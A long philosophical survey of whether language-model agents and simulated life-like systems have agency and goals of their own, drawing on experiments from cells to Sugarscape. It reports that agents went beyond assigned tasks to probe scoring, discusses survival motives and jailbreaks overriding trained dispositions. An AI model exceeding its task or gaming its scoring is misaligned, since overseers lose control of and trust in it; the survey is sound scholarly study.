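The case is weaker for a language model without the added files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that its desires are stable enough for it to count as an agent. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then trained a probe, a small separate program, to read the board position from the network's internal activity, and it was wrong about only 1.7% of the squares. But a system can represent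 a board without wanting to win, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether chatbots' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They call the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive.

### Whether the words mean anything

A sceptic may reply that the sentence about the party means nothing to the resident. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that these outputs could have literal meanings only if the models had certain kinds of intention, which the models cannot plausibly have. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend a milder view, that a model passes on information as a library does. On this view, even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from the human texts the model was trained on. Lederman and Mahowald then challenge the view with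 cases of novel reference, in which a model seems to refer to something new and so has no earlier writer's reference to inherit.

The dispute over meaning does not settle whether the resident acts, because the sentence in the file leads to invitations wherever the word "party" gets its meaning. People also use words they only half understand. In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) admits that he could not identify an elm, an ash or a beech, although he more or less understands a sentence about them. He thinks it is easier to ask whether the models converse for reasons. People ask a question because they want to know something and believe the hearer may know it. On that approach, too, the main issue is whether a language model wants anything.

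### Long tasks and unfamiliar games

The model behind Smallville's residents was a version of GPT-3.5, and current systems can do far more. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The figure does not measure how long the model itself ran.

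ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system explores interactive environments it has never seen before. They resemble small video games without instructions, so the player has to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. The revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best AI system scored 0.50% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and is the same for every developer's model.

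These results are good evidence of control. A player that only repeated sequences of moves from its training would fail in a game with unfamiliar rules, and finishing a task that would take a person two working days requires a great deal of adjustment. But we cannot tell from these results exactly which system has the control. On the same day, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with a second harness, which had features OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model works from, and the model scored 99.9%. The trained network was the same in both tests, so some of the ability to win belongs to the network and its surrounding software together.

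Scores are even weaker evidence of goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system may have the goal but fail because it lacks the ability, or succeed because the same behaviour happens to serve some other goal.

Researchers studied a fairly small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved one square at a time across a grid towards a goal. The model received a text version of the whole grid. As expected, it did worse on larger grids and grids with more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. It seemed to be responding to where the goal was, since a preference for one direction would have affected its performance on the altered grids.

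In another version, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The experimenters then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. Those moves alone don't show that the agent wanted keys, because it may just as well have learned from its training texts that keys in games are usually worth having.

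Arghal and colleagues also used probes inside the model and found a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, as well as plans several moves long. The agent's moves mostly fitted the map, so a bad move could come from a mistaken map rather than a different goal. The probe results are better evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal than its success rate alone. But the experimenters had given the agent its goal in the instructions, and in ARC-AGI-3 the designers decide what counts as winning, even though the player has to discover it. Neither test shows what the system would pursue if nobody had set it a task.

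Fluent conversation is even weaker evidence of agency. Macrine (2026) argues in *The Embodied Hijack* that throughout human evolution only living, vulnerable bodies could keep up a responsive conversation, so people react to fluent conversation as a sign of an agent even when they know the speaker is a machine. She also holds that intelligence and the ability to generate goals vary independently. On her account, language models are highly intelligent but generate no goals, while a nematode worm generates goals with very little intelligence. Her explanation of people's reactions is plausible. But the fact that a talking machine doesn't maintain itself shows that it lacks goals only if goals depend on self-maintenance, and that claim needs an argument.

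### Three conditions applied to ChatGPT

In *Transforming Agency* (2024, updated for journal publication in 2025), Barandiaran and Almendros apply the 2009 definition of agency to ChatGPT and similar systems. They accept that someone who equates the mind with information processing would find it hard to deny that language models are agents. But they conclude that these systems fail the conditions of individuality and normativity, and partly fail the condition of interactional asymmetry.

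On individuality, they find it difficult even to say which thing the agent would be. The candidates are the text passing through the network, the network itself, and the hardware. The network is a fixed series of mathematical operations that transform any text in the same way, and the hardware works the same whatever program it runs. None of the three produces or repairs itself by answering questions, and conversations after training leave no trace in the network.

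An agent that works for days is a slightly different case, because it writes notes and small programs that affect what it does later. But the network still works as before if someone deletes them, and nobody has shown that the notes and programs maintain one another in the way a habit might maintain itself.

On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model is in no danger of breaking down and does not set its own goals, because its developers choose the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. They see a symptom of this in ChatGPT, which can often find an error in its earlier answer if someone asks it to look but never notices it unprompted. Although they think the model has no purpose itself, they call its output "purpose-structured", because the model learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, and "purpose-bound", because later training keeps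 its answers within limits that people can make sense of.

The evidence about mistakes is out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that small errors build up without supervision, so an agent whose steps are 98% accurate could still put the cake in the fridge. If each of 100 steps had a 98% chance of success and failures went uncorrected, the agent would complete the whole task only about 13% of the time. An agent that completes half of a set of very long tasks is almost certainly correcting many of its own mistakes. But their main objection still stands. An agent that notices its program has failed a test has detected a failure by some standard, and they can ask whether that standard is the agent's own.

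They concede most on the condition of interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts ChatGPT, and they compare what follows to something rolling down a slope until it reaches an answer. But each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. With memory and tools, a model can change the slope as it rolls, which makes it more of a source of what happens.

They propose calling such a system an "interlocutor automaton". An automaton carries out complicated operations without supervision but cannot define its own identity or norms. The system is an interlocutor both because it can hold a conversation and because it acts as a go-between, connecting people or other machines with the enormous written record it learned from. They also call it a library that talks. On their account, the human partner supplies much of what makes the conversation feel real, as people do when they imagine talking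 to an absent friend.

The term describes a chatbot well and credits it with more than parroting. It is less apt for an agent that repairs software overnight, because no human partner is there to complete the exchange, and the repaired program works whatever anyone imagines. Barandiaran and Almendros call such a system a task performer, where a task is something that a machine can carry out as an operation and a person can carry out as an action. To say that the agent only performs an operation, they have to rely on its lack of individuality and norms.

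### Memory, identity and prompts

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object to language-model agents on different grounds. They argue that anything we count as an agent must be identifiable as one thing, remain the same thing for a while, and be reasonably consistent. Four features of language models make this difficult:

- **They are stateless.** The network keeps no record of one exchange when it begins the next.
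- **They involve chance.** The same prompt can produce different answers.
- **They are sensitive to wording.** A small change in the prompt can change the answer a great deal.
- **They work through language.** Everything reaches the network as a description in words or word fragments, which may leave something out.

Perrier and Bennett think that memory, tools and planning reduce these problems but do not eliminate them. A memory file is only more input text for the network, and the network's output may contradict it. Several agents can also run on one network or share parts of the same memory, which makes it unclear how many agents there are.

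Whether a language model has an internal state depends partly on what we count as the system. Barandiaran and Almendros say that ChatGPT has none, and they are right that the trained network is the same after a conversation as before it. But while a network is processing text, it has internal states that bear on what it will do, and Arghal and colleagues decoded a map and a plan from such states. A long-running agent, counted together with its memory files and the record of its task, also has a state that changes at every step and affects the next one.

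It doesn't seem to matter much that the memory is outside the network. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They say he regains his agency this way, so relying on files can't by itself stop a language-model agent from being an agent. Leonard also has a living body, but that raises the question of self-maintenance again, which is separate from where he keeps his memories.

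Randomness is not a serious obstacle to agency either, because it can change an agent's route without changing its goal. The grid experiment used random sampling, and the agent still reached the goal in every run with a key and a door. Sensitivity to a prompt's wording is a more serious problem because it can change the goal as well. Perrier and Bennett mention jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

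They consider the reply that people are inconsistent too, and answer that a person continues to exist however anyone describes her, whereas the identity of a language-model agent depends on the text that describes it. This seems to be a real difference. If someone rewrote the description of the Smallville resident, the town would have a different character, even though the network behind it was the same. But uncertainty about how many agents there are does not show that there are none, just as a gardener can be unsure whether a strawberry patch is one plant or twenty without doubting that something is growing there.

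Barandiaran and Almendros also say that the prompt fully drives a language model. A person normally writes each prompt for a chatbot. In a long task, a person writes the first instruction, and after that the model's input is mostly the results of its own earlier steps. The system then no longer acts only in reply to somebody, but somebody still has to start the process, even if only by setting a timer. An employee may also start work because her manager asks, but she would do something with her day if nobody asked.

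### Goals that came from someone else

Critics mainly object that any goals these systems have come from people. Philosophers say that a road sign has derived intentionality, meaning that it is about the bend ahead only because people use it to mean that. Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models likewise get their purposes indirectly, from texts people wrote, and then produce texts that shape what people write next. The Smallville resident tries to give a party because Park and colleagues wrote that goal into its description.

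The reply to Fulda about thermostats and missiles also applies here, since natural selection and upbringing instil goals too. A girl may play the violin because her parents decided before she was born that she would, and rewarded her for practising. If she now spends her evenings on a difficult passage, it would be absurd to say that the goal is her parents' and not hers. So a goal can become someone's own even if somebody else instilled it on purpose.

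The origin of a goal can't settle whether it belongs to the system. The critics could answer that natural selection has no purposes, so our liking for sugar didn't come from anyone else's purpose. But the violinist's parents did have a purpose. Models also learn some things in training that their developers didn't want, such as the grid agent's pursuit of useless keys. Wong similarly says that artificial agents can act even if their agency depends on human agency.

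A better test may be whether someone else is directing the behaviour as it happens. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the example of a marionette, whose movements could be as complex as a person's. We don't attribute desires to it, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. The resident passes this test, since nobody at Park's laboratory decided which neighbour it should invite first. But a thermostat passes too, because the householder doesn't think about each click of the switch. The test therefore rules out puppets, but passing it doesn't show that a system has goals of its own.

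van Lier and Muñoz-Gil look instead at the history of the individual system. They distinguish being self-driven, in the sense of running for a long time without human help, from being authentic. What an authentic system does depends on what it has itself experienced and learned. A laboratory robot that designs and runs experiments is self-driven, but people have prescribed what it does and how. They conclude that language models are not yet agents, but suggest that the Smallville design, combined with tools of the kind chemists have given to language models, might lead to one.

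The violinist fits their condition well, since years of lessons and concerts have shaped what she wants from music. An agent that has worked for one company for months and learned what usually goes wrong there would also come closer to meeting it than a new copy of the same agent. However, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that single-celled organisms are authentic, because their reactions depend on their kind and not on what they have learned as individuals. On their account, an artificial system could become an agent even though the bacterium is not one. Defenders of self-maintenance will take that as a reason to reject the condition.

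Barandiaran and Almendros allow some of an agent's norms to come from outside it. They say that a system able to create its own norms can also accept commands and make external norms its own, though it may also revolt. On their view, a norm is the agent's own if it has become part of something the agent maintains. Their example is a philosopher who wants to write a good paper. This goal is connected with her other plans, her interests and her idea of herself as a philosopher, so she could not drop it without disturbing them.

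The goals in a language-model agent's instructions are not connected in this way. If somebody rewrites the line about the party to say that the resident wants to prevent one, the program has no means of resisting the change. An instructed goal is more like an errand. Dispositions from training are more firmly fixed. In one method that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and its developers then train it on the improved answers. The disposition persists when the principles are no longer in the prompt, and the model may refuse an instruction that conflicts with them. To that extent it resembles a character trait. But jailbreaks show that clever wording can override it, and experimenters would have to vary the instructions widely to find out how firm it is.

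As with the chess program and the cheetah, pursuing a goal is different from having something at stake in reaching it. Long-running language-model agents can have goals of their own in the weaker sense that the goals organise what they do, even if those goals came from training or instructions. The test scores, memory files and decoded plans do not show that the agents also have something at stake.

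Language alone is not enough even for goals in the weaker sense, because most of the difference between the agent and a chatbot comes from memory, tools and repeated feedback. Language also helps by letting the agent take on a goal that someone states in a sentence and write down a plan that it later checks and revises.

Philosophers who follow Brandom will require more of an agent than either kind of goal. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that in a conversation with a language model only the human takes on commitments, answers for them and decides what counts as correct. On this view, making the model more capable would not change this, because taking part in a practice of giving reasons depends on standing, not skill. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems that standing. He may well be right about responsibility, but neither his argument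 nor Brandom's account rules out minimal agency.

Training can also produce goals that nobody stated. In August 2026, METR reported on agents that had gone far beyond their assigned task and found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked. Training that rewards high scores would make a system look for this information even if it had no tendency to preserve itself, so the behavior does not by itself show a survival motive, even if a low score could lead developers to replace the model. To find such a motive, experimenters would have to separate it from the pursuit of high scores, for example by giving an agent a choice between a higher score and staying in operation.

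## Experiments with artificial systems that must keep themselves going without language

Language models learn from text that often describes people trying to stay alive, so a model that acts to keep itself running may only be imitating them. Systems that never learned a language don't have this problem. Researchers have built simulated cells, moving patterns and learning programs that can break down or run out of energy, and have studied what these systems do to prevent it. Most of the systems are very simple, which makes it easier to tell how much of their behaviour the designers built in.

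### A cell that steers by its own metabolism

*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) simulates a cell that, unlike *E. coli*, has no sensors. Inside the cell, a catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction) turns a raw material and an energy-rich resource into more of itself. The catalyst also decays, so the cell gradually loses it wherever either ingredient is too scarce.

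This chemistry affects movement through a single rule: the more catalyst the cell contains, the more likely it is to tumble instead of swimming straight. A starving cell therefore travels, while a well-fed one mostly turns on the spot. The cell wanders until it reaches a place where its metabolism runs well and then tends to stay there, without ever comparing one place with another.

Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square 200 units wide and put both resources around one point, where the cells gathered. They then changed the conditions:

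- When they added a second kind of food throughout the square, the cells stayed roughly where they were and no longer gathered at the source of the first.
- With two kinds of food in separate corners, cells gathered in both. Halfway through, the experimenters added a chemical that stopped the cells from using one kind. The cells no longer stayed in that corner but still gathered in the other.
- Cells moved away from a chemical that disrupted their metabolism, although they had no sensor for it.
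- In one version, the cells could find a necessary ingredient only along the left edge. Cells that had picked it up there later gathered at a source of food on the right, which did not hold cells that lacked the ingredient.

Biologists have observed behaviour like the first two results in the bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*. The simulated cells also have a flexibility that a fixed sensing circuit lacks. If their food became poisonous, they would move on, because the poison would reduce their catalyst. But the link between catalyst and tumbling is fixed. If someone reversed it, starving cells would turn on the spot and well-fed ones would swim away, and nothing in the model could correct this.

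Egbert and colleagues chose that link themselves. They also set the energies of the reactions by hand, partly to make the model show the behaviour they wanted to study. Swimming uses up nothing in the cells, so even a cell with almost no catalyst left keeps moving. Egbert and colleagues report that a simpler reaction, in which the catalyst doesn't help make more of itself, could have produced much of the same behaviour. The flexibility therefore comes from steering by what food does to the cell's chemistry, and depends much less on whether that chemistry maintains itself.

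### Steering by need and steering by food

A later model tested whether a cell that steers by its metabolism stays alive more often than one that steers by the food around it. In Egbert (2013), *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a simulated cell dies if its metabolic products run out, and bursts if it accumulates too many. Egbert compared four strategies:

1. Seek a fixed level of food outside the cell.
2. Seek a fixed level of metabolic products inside it.
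3. Seek more food whenever the products are falling, and less whenever they are rising.
4. Use the third strategy when products are low and the first when they are high.

Egbert searched for the settings at which each strategy kept the cell alive from the most starting conditions, so that none would do worse merely because he had tuned it badly. Seeking a fixed level of food worked better than seeking a fixed level of products. Following the rise and fall of the products worked better than either, and the combined strategy worked best. The four strategies ranked in much the same order when he put the cells in a simulated space with a gradient of food.

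The two simplest strategies both fail when a cell has nearly run out of products. The cell needs extra food for a while, but the first strategy takes it to the usual level of food, where it starves. The second strategy takes it to richer and richer food until its products approach their target, and by then there is so much food around it that it bursts. Following the rise and fall of the growth rate works better because that rate depends on both the food outside and the products inside.

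Egbert warns that the first two strategies might rank in the opposite order in a different model. The combined strategy also had six adjustable settings, while the others had two each, so some of its lead may come from the extra settings. Still, a cell that ignored its internal state survived more often than one that responded only to its internal state, which counts against any general claim that a system does better by responding to its own needs.

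### Patterns that hold together

Egbert gave his cells a body from the start. In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) looked for rules under which a body would form by itself. They used Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which each square of a grid has a value between 0 and 1. At every step, a program raises or lowers each value according to the values nearby, using the same rules everywhere. Under many rules, every pattern soon vanishes or spreads out of control. Moving patterns are especially fragile because they have to grow at the front while they die away at the back.

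The rules have 132 adjustable numbers. Hamon and colleagues wrote a search program that picked a target position on the grid and started from the rules that had so far brought a pattern closest to it. The program then adjusted the rules and the starting pattern so that, after 50 steps, a compact, disc-shaped pattern would appear at the target. As the search went on, it chose more distant targets, some in an area with eight randomly placed obstacles that erased any part of a pattern that entered them.

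Hamon and colleagues counted a pattern as a sensorimotor agent if it stayed in one piece, travelled a minimum distance and survived at least 95% of 50 test runs. Each run lasted 2,000 steps and included 24 obstacles, one of them directly in the pattern's path. These requirements are looser than the three conditions in Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, because a pattern can meet them without having a norm of its own. For comparison, Hamon and colleagues also ran a random search with the same number of simulations.

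| | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | about 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Moving patterns that held together | 486 | 30 |
| Patterns that also passed the obstacle test | 261 | 20 |

The guided search found 486 moving patterns, about 16 times as many as the random search's 30, but a smaller share of them passed the obstacle test (54% against 67%). Thirty is a small sample, and the 486 include patterns from early in the guided search, before it used obstacles. Even so, these counts do not show that training with obstacles made the patterns robust. Hamon and colleagues got better evidence from a further experiment that took the obstacles out of the training. They concluded that the obstacles had contributed to the patterns' robustness, and that distant targets alone did not explain it.

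The researchers also ran the ten best patterns in 45 tests under conditions that the search had not used. The patterns nearly always survived among up to 48 obstacles, and they survived when the program skipped random updates. Fast-moving obstacles and heavy noise destroyed many of them. When the researchers erased part of a pattern by hand, the missing part grew back and the pattern changed direction. Patterns get round obstacles in the same way, by regrowing after the damage, and no central part controls them.

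These patterns need no food, and their material can appear from nothing. Hamon and colleagues built the obstacles and trained the patterns to reach a chosen location in a compact shape. The patterns had to hold together partly because the target required it and partly because it helped them get there. So a target set by a designer, unrelated to the pattern's needs, was enough to produce a system that repairs itself.

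The obstacle tests don't show how much of what a pattern does next depends on the pattern and how much on its surroundings. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* tries to measure this in the Game of Life. Each square has eight neighbours, each on or off, which gives 256 possible surroundings. In the 56 cases with exactly three neighbours on, the square is on at the next step, whatever its present state. In the 28 cases with exactly two on, it stays as it is, and in the remaining 172 it is off. Its own state therefore makes a difference in only 28 of the 256 cases, about 11%.

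The paper then examines all the possible surroundings of several larger patterns, up to about 16.8 million cases for one pattern. It reports only one change, from an L-shaped pattern to a row of three, in which the pattern's own state had more influence than the surroundings. This result is provisional because the paper has not been peer reviewed and the inequality it gives for this exception also holds for its figures for gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid.

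The patterns in that study don't have to do anything to survive, so the study cannot test whether survival pressure produces agency. It does show a difficulty with defining agency as self-determination. As the paper acknowledges, the more completely a system's present state determines its next one, the less room there is for a decision.

### Reward as a return to balance

Neither Egbert's cells nor Hamon's patterns learn from the results of what they do. Reinforcement learning adds this, but *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* points out that most theories of it do not explain how the value of food arises from the needs of a body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as the meeting of such needs. Their theory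 uses two quantities:

drive = distance between the internal state and its set point

reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

The set point is the healthy value, and β is a positive constant that scales the reward. Suppose the set point for energy is 10, β is 1 and an item of food supplies 3 units of energy.

| Energy before eating | Drive before | Energy after eating | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
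| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 12 | 2 | −1 |

The same food rewards a hungry learner and punishes one that is nearly full. A learner also gets a negative reward when it loses energy without eating. If its energy falls from 7 to 6 while it looks for food, its drive grows from 3 to 4 and the reward is −1.

A body usually has several needs at once. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* explains, Keramati and Gutkin treat the internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable. If we measure the drive as the straight-line distance from the point where all needs are met, a learner that is 4 units short of energy and 3 short of water has a drive of 5. Drinking 3 units of water reduces the drive to 4, for a reward of 1. The same drink would give a reward of 3 to a learner that was 3 units short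 of water but had enough energy.

Keramati and Gutkin argue mathematically that seeking these rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable. We can see the connection by adding up the rewards over time. Reinforcement learners normally count later rewards for less, multiplying them by a discount factor γ (a number just below 1) for each step of delay. If D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later and so on, and β is 1, then:

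total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The learner cannot change D₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping its later drives small. But the sum has infinitely many terms, which assumes that the learner never dies. If it dies at the set point, the remaining terms disappear and it loses nothing, so rewarding balance is not quite the same as rewarding survival.

### When learners share food

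In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) ran a food-sharing experiment based on a study of capuchin monkeys that passed food to each other through a mesh. A learner, called the Possessor, can eat food or pass it to a Partner that can do nothing for itself. Each has either high or low energy. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and low energy stays low until that individual gets food. The run ends if either stays low for ten steps in a row.

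Yoshida and Man assigned a drive of about 3.00 to low energy and 0.05 to high energy, so the Possessor received a reward of about 2.94 (before scaling) when its energy recovered. In some versions, they coupled the two agents by adding half the Partner's drive to the Possessor's, so the Possessor also received about 1.47 when the Partner's energy recovered. They trained each version 20 times.

| Possessor observes Partner's energy | Energy states coupled | Result |
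|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| No | Yes | Passes food often, whether or not the Partner needs it |
| Yes | Yes | Passes food more selectively, when the Partner's energy is low |

Surprisingly, an uncoupled Possessor fails to share food even though its own run ends when its Partner starves. This is because, under the reward formula, eating always protects the Possessor's own energy, passing food puts that energy at risk, and a Possessor with high energy gains almost nothing from a longer run. The Possessor is under survival pressure, since it will soon be cut off if it doesn't share, but the reward gives the learner no reason to respond to that pressure.

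The same contrast appeared when the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares. In this version, energy falls by 0.003 at each step, and the run ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. A Partner that started at the set point of 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps. Yoshida and Man also tried this version without letting the Possessor detect the Partner's energy directly. Instead, the Possessor received an outward display of five numbers that depended on the Partner's energy, and learned to interpret it by comparing its own displays with its own energy.

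With this training, runs lasted about 350 steps on average if the Possessor only observed the Partner, roughly as long as a Partner can last without food. They lasted 2,147 steps with coupling alone and between 2,625 and 2,812 with both observation and coupling. Even when the Possessor's interpretation of the displays was random and untrained, the pair lasted an average of 1,628 steps with coupling alone. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and suggest that it may be related to energy varying continuously in this version.

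In a third version, both learners can move about a field and fetch food. If a learner's energy falls below −0.7, it can no longer move and will starve unless the other feeds it. Coupled learners sometimes brought food to an immobile partner, which could then move again. This version is closer to an animal's situation, because a learner in poor condition is less able to improve it.

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) counts the exchange of displays and food as linguistic participation. That seems generous, because each display follows automatically from an energy level, and the Partner cannot choose or withhold it. Even if the displays were language, sharing did not depend on them, since it also appeared in the first experiment, which had no displays.

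The agents learned when and where to deliver food, but Yoshida and Man built concern for the Partner into the reward. Their comparison shows that the Possessor helped because its reward was coupled to the Partner's energy, and that knowing about the Partner's need was not enough. It does not show that the reward had to be homeostatic, because a designer could give the Possessor the same number of points as a bonus whenever the Partner's energy went up.

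### Information that helps a system persist

Egbert's cells use their chemistry to find food, and Hamon's patterns change course when an obstacle deforms them. In both cases, something inside the system corresponds to something outside, and this correspondence helps the system last. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure how much it helps. They compare the system's normal behavior with what would happen if the match between its internal states and its environment were scrambled. The more scrambling reduces the system's chance of persisting, the more the information matters to the system.

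Imagine a simple creature that has to open one of two boxes each day and survives only if it finds food. The food is equally often on the left and on the right, and a faint smell leads the creature to the correct box 90% of the time. Scrambling leaves the creature choosing each box as often as before, but its choices no longer match the position of the food. Its chance of surviving the day falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the information was worth 0.4. (Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure persistence by how well a system remains in an orderly, low-entropy state, but the chance of survival is easier to follow.)

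Suppose the creature also registers, without error, whether the boxes are red or blue, and colour has nothing to do with food. It then has 1 bit of information about colour and about 0.53 bits about the position of the food. But scrambling the colour information would not affect its survival. The amount of information a system has is therefore a poor guide to how much that information helps it survive.

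The measure also separates survival from control. The cup-fetching robot on mains power needs information about where the cups are. If someone scrambled that information, the robot would fetch few cups but run just as long, so the information has no value by this measure. People who think control is enough for agency will say that the measure leaves out what makes the robot an agent, while those who think agency consists in self-maintenance can use it to find out which of a system's responses serve that end.

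This measure is less useful for testing whether survival pressure produces agency. A high value means that the information now helps the system persist, but the system could have acquired it through natural selection, a reward or an engineer's design.

### A survival goal and an ordinary reward

The simulations give good evidence that a system can respond flexibly to threats without language, provided that the threats affect the processes that produce its behaviour. They show less clearly whether a survival goal adds anything that an ordinary reward would not. Egbert's 2013 comparison comes closest to testing this, but his four strategies all served the same end and differed in the information they used. Hamon and colleagues compared training with and without obstacles, but rewarded arrival at a target in both cases. Yoshida and Man compared coupled and uncoupled learners, all of which had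 homeostatic rewards.

A direct test would train two learners with the same body, senses and learning method, but give one a homeostatic reward, for keeping its energy near a set level, and the other an ordinary reward. The result would depend on which ordinary reward the experimenter chose. If it were 3 points for every item of food, the learner would earn the same reward for eating at energy 9 as at energy 4. The homeostatic learner should then live longer where too much energy is fatal, as it is on Yoshida and Man's row of squares.

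But the designer could instead write a table that gave 3 points for eating at energy 4 and −1 for eating at energy 9. A learning algorithm receives only the numbers, so if the table agreed with the drive formula in every situation, a learner trained with the table would learn in the same way as one trained with the formula, and we couldn't distinguish them by their behaviour. Anyone who thinks that only one of them has a goal of its own must therefore base that view on where the reward comes from, and perhaps on whether a simulated body can have needs.

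The formula has a practical advantage when circumstances change. If each item of food shrinks from 3 units to 1, eating at energy 9 brings the learner exactly to its set point, and the formula gives a reward of 1 instead of −1. With a fixed table of rewards, the designer would have to notice the change and rewrite the table. An experimenter could train both learners on one kind of food, replace it with another, and measure how quickly each adjusts.

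A further control for the food-sharing experiment would give the Possessor one point for every step until the run ended. Since the run ends if the Partner starves, passing food would earn the Possessor more points in the long run, even without any coupling. If the Possessor learned to share, a reward for lasting longer would have produced help that a reward for bodily balance did not.

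## Experiments that give language-using systems something to lose

The simulated cells, patterns and food-sharers could break down but had no real language, while a chatbot has language but nothing to lose. One group of enactive philosophers thinks that only a vulnerable being that takes part in shared activities uses language in the full sense. By that standard, a language model might come closer to being a linguistic agent if what it said affected whether it could carry on, but not just by writing better sentences. To connect language with survival, some researchers put language models in simulated worlds where they can die, and others start with a simulated body that wears out and give it a few things to say.

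### Language as an activity of living bodies

Di Paolo, Cuffari and De Jaegher, in *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), argue that language is a new way of being embodied, not an extra skill. They describe three kinds of human embodiment: organic (being a living organism), sensorimotor (having practised ways of moving and perceiving) and intersubjective (being someone whom other people address and respond to). Words can affect all three. For example, a girl slows down at the top of the stairs when her father calls "careful", and a year later she may say the word to herself.

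*From participatory sense-making to language* (Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher, 2014) defines "languaging" as a form of social agency in which people regulate both themselves and their interaction. For example, when two people carry a sofa through a doorway and one says "left a bit", she adjusts her own grip and also changes what they are doing together.

This account reverses Davidson's order of explanation. He held that a creature needs a shared language before it can think or act, which made it hard to describe a child who is still learning to speak. Cuffari and colleagues see the child as a living body that already acts with other people and finds new ways to manage those interactions as she learns to speak. They also discuss the evidence that children under three talk competently before they can reason about other people's beliefs, and they think conversation doesn't depend on such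 reasoning.

Critics doubt that ideas drawn from the biology of single cells can explain how people talk about next year's taxes. Cuffari and colleagues reject the sharp division between "low" and "high" thinking that they say this objection assumes. Someone who thinks about next year, they reply, does so here and now, in surroundings that other people's words have already shaped. This reply gives a place to look for an explanation but doesn't yet supply one, and they spend most of their article trying to trace how coordination between two bodies could develop into speech.

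*Large Models of What?* (Birhane and McGann, 2024) applies the theory to language models. It argues that crediting a model with human linguistic ability assumes that a language is a complete thing that enough data could capture. If language is an activity, a body of text is only what that activity has left behind. Birhane and McGann name embodiment, participation and precariousness as features of human language use that the models lack. Their example is algospeak, the coded wording that people adopt to get past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". A language model can also write "unalive", but it doesn't risk losing an account or failing to reach friends.

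Defining "language" as something that vulnerable bodies do together risks settling the dispute without an experiment, since language models would lack it by definition. Not all enactive philosophers draw the line at vulnerable bodies. Chen and Chen mention that Tom Froese regards the most advanced language models as a non-biological form of sense-making, with a kind of embodiment that depends on technology.

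No experiment could prove the theory's constitutive claim, but experiments can test the related causal claim that a system will use language differently if its words affect whether it continues to exist. These experiments need to compare systems that differ in what they have to lose and in as little else as possible.

### Language models in worlds where they can die

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. In the adapted version, the grid is 30 × 30 squares. Moving one square uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1 and reproducing uses 150, while each food source supplies 50. An agent can also send messages, share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. At every step, a language model receives a list of what is nearby, the agent's energy level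 and the agent's notes from the last three steps. The model then writes out its reasoning and chooses an action.

Masumori and Ikegami did not instruct the agents to survive, but in the prompt they told each agent that it would "die" if its energy fell below zero and that it could "attack and kill" others. They also asked for its "thoughts and feelings". At each step, the agent received a report that could include its parent, its descendants and the number of steps it had "survived".

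In a world with plenty of food, agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their number grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami think this suggests an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But the agents had only six actions to choose from: reproducing, staying put and moving in four directions. A program that chose among these at random would also reproduce soon after it had enough energy. Masumori and Ikegami compared the agents' movements with a random walk, and their reproduction should be compared with random choice too.

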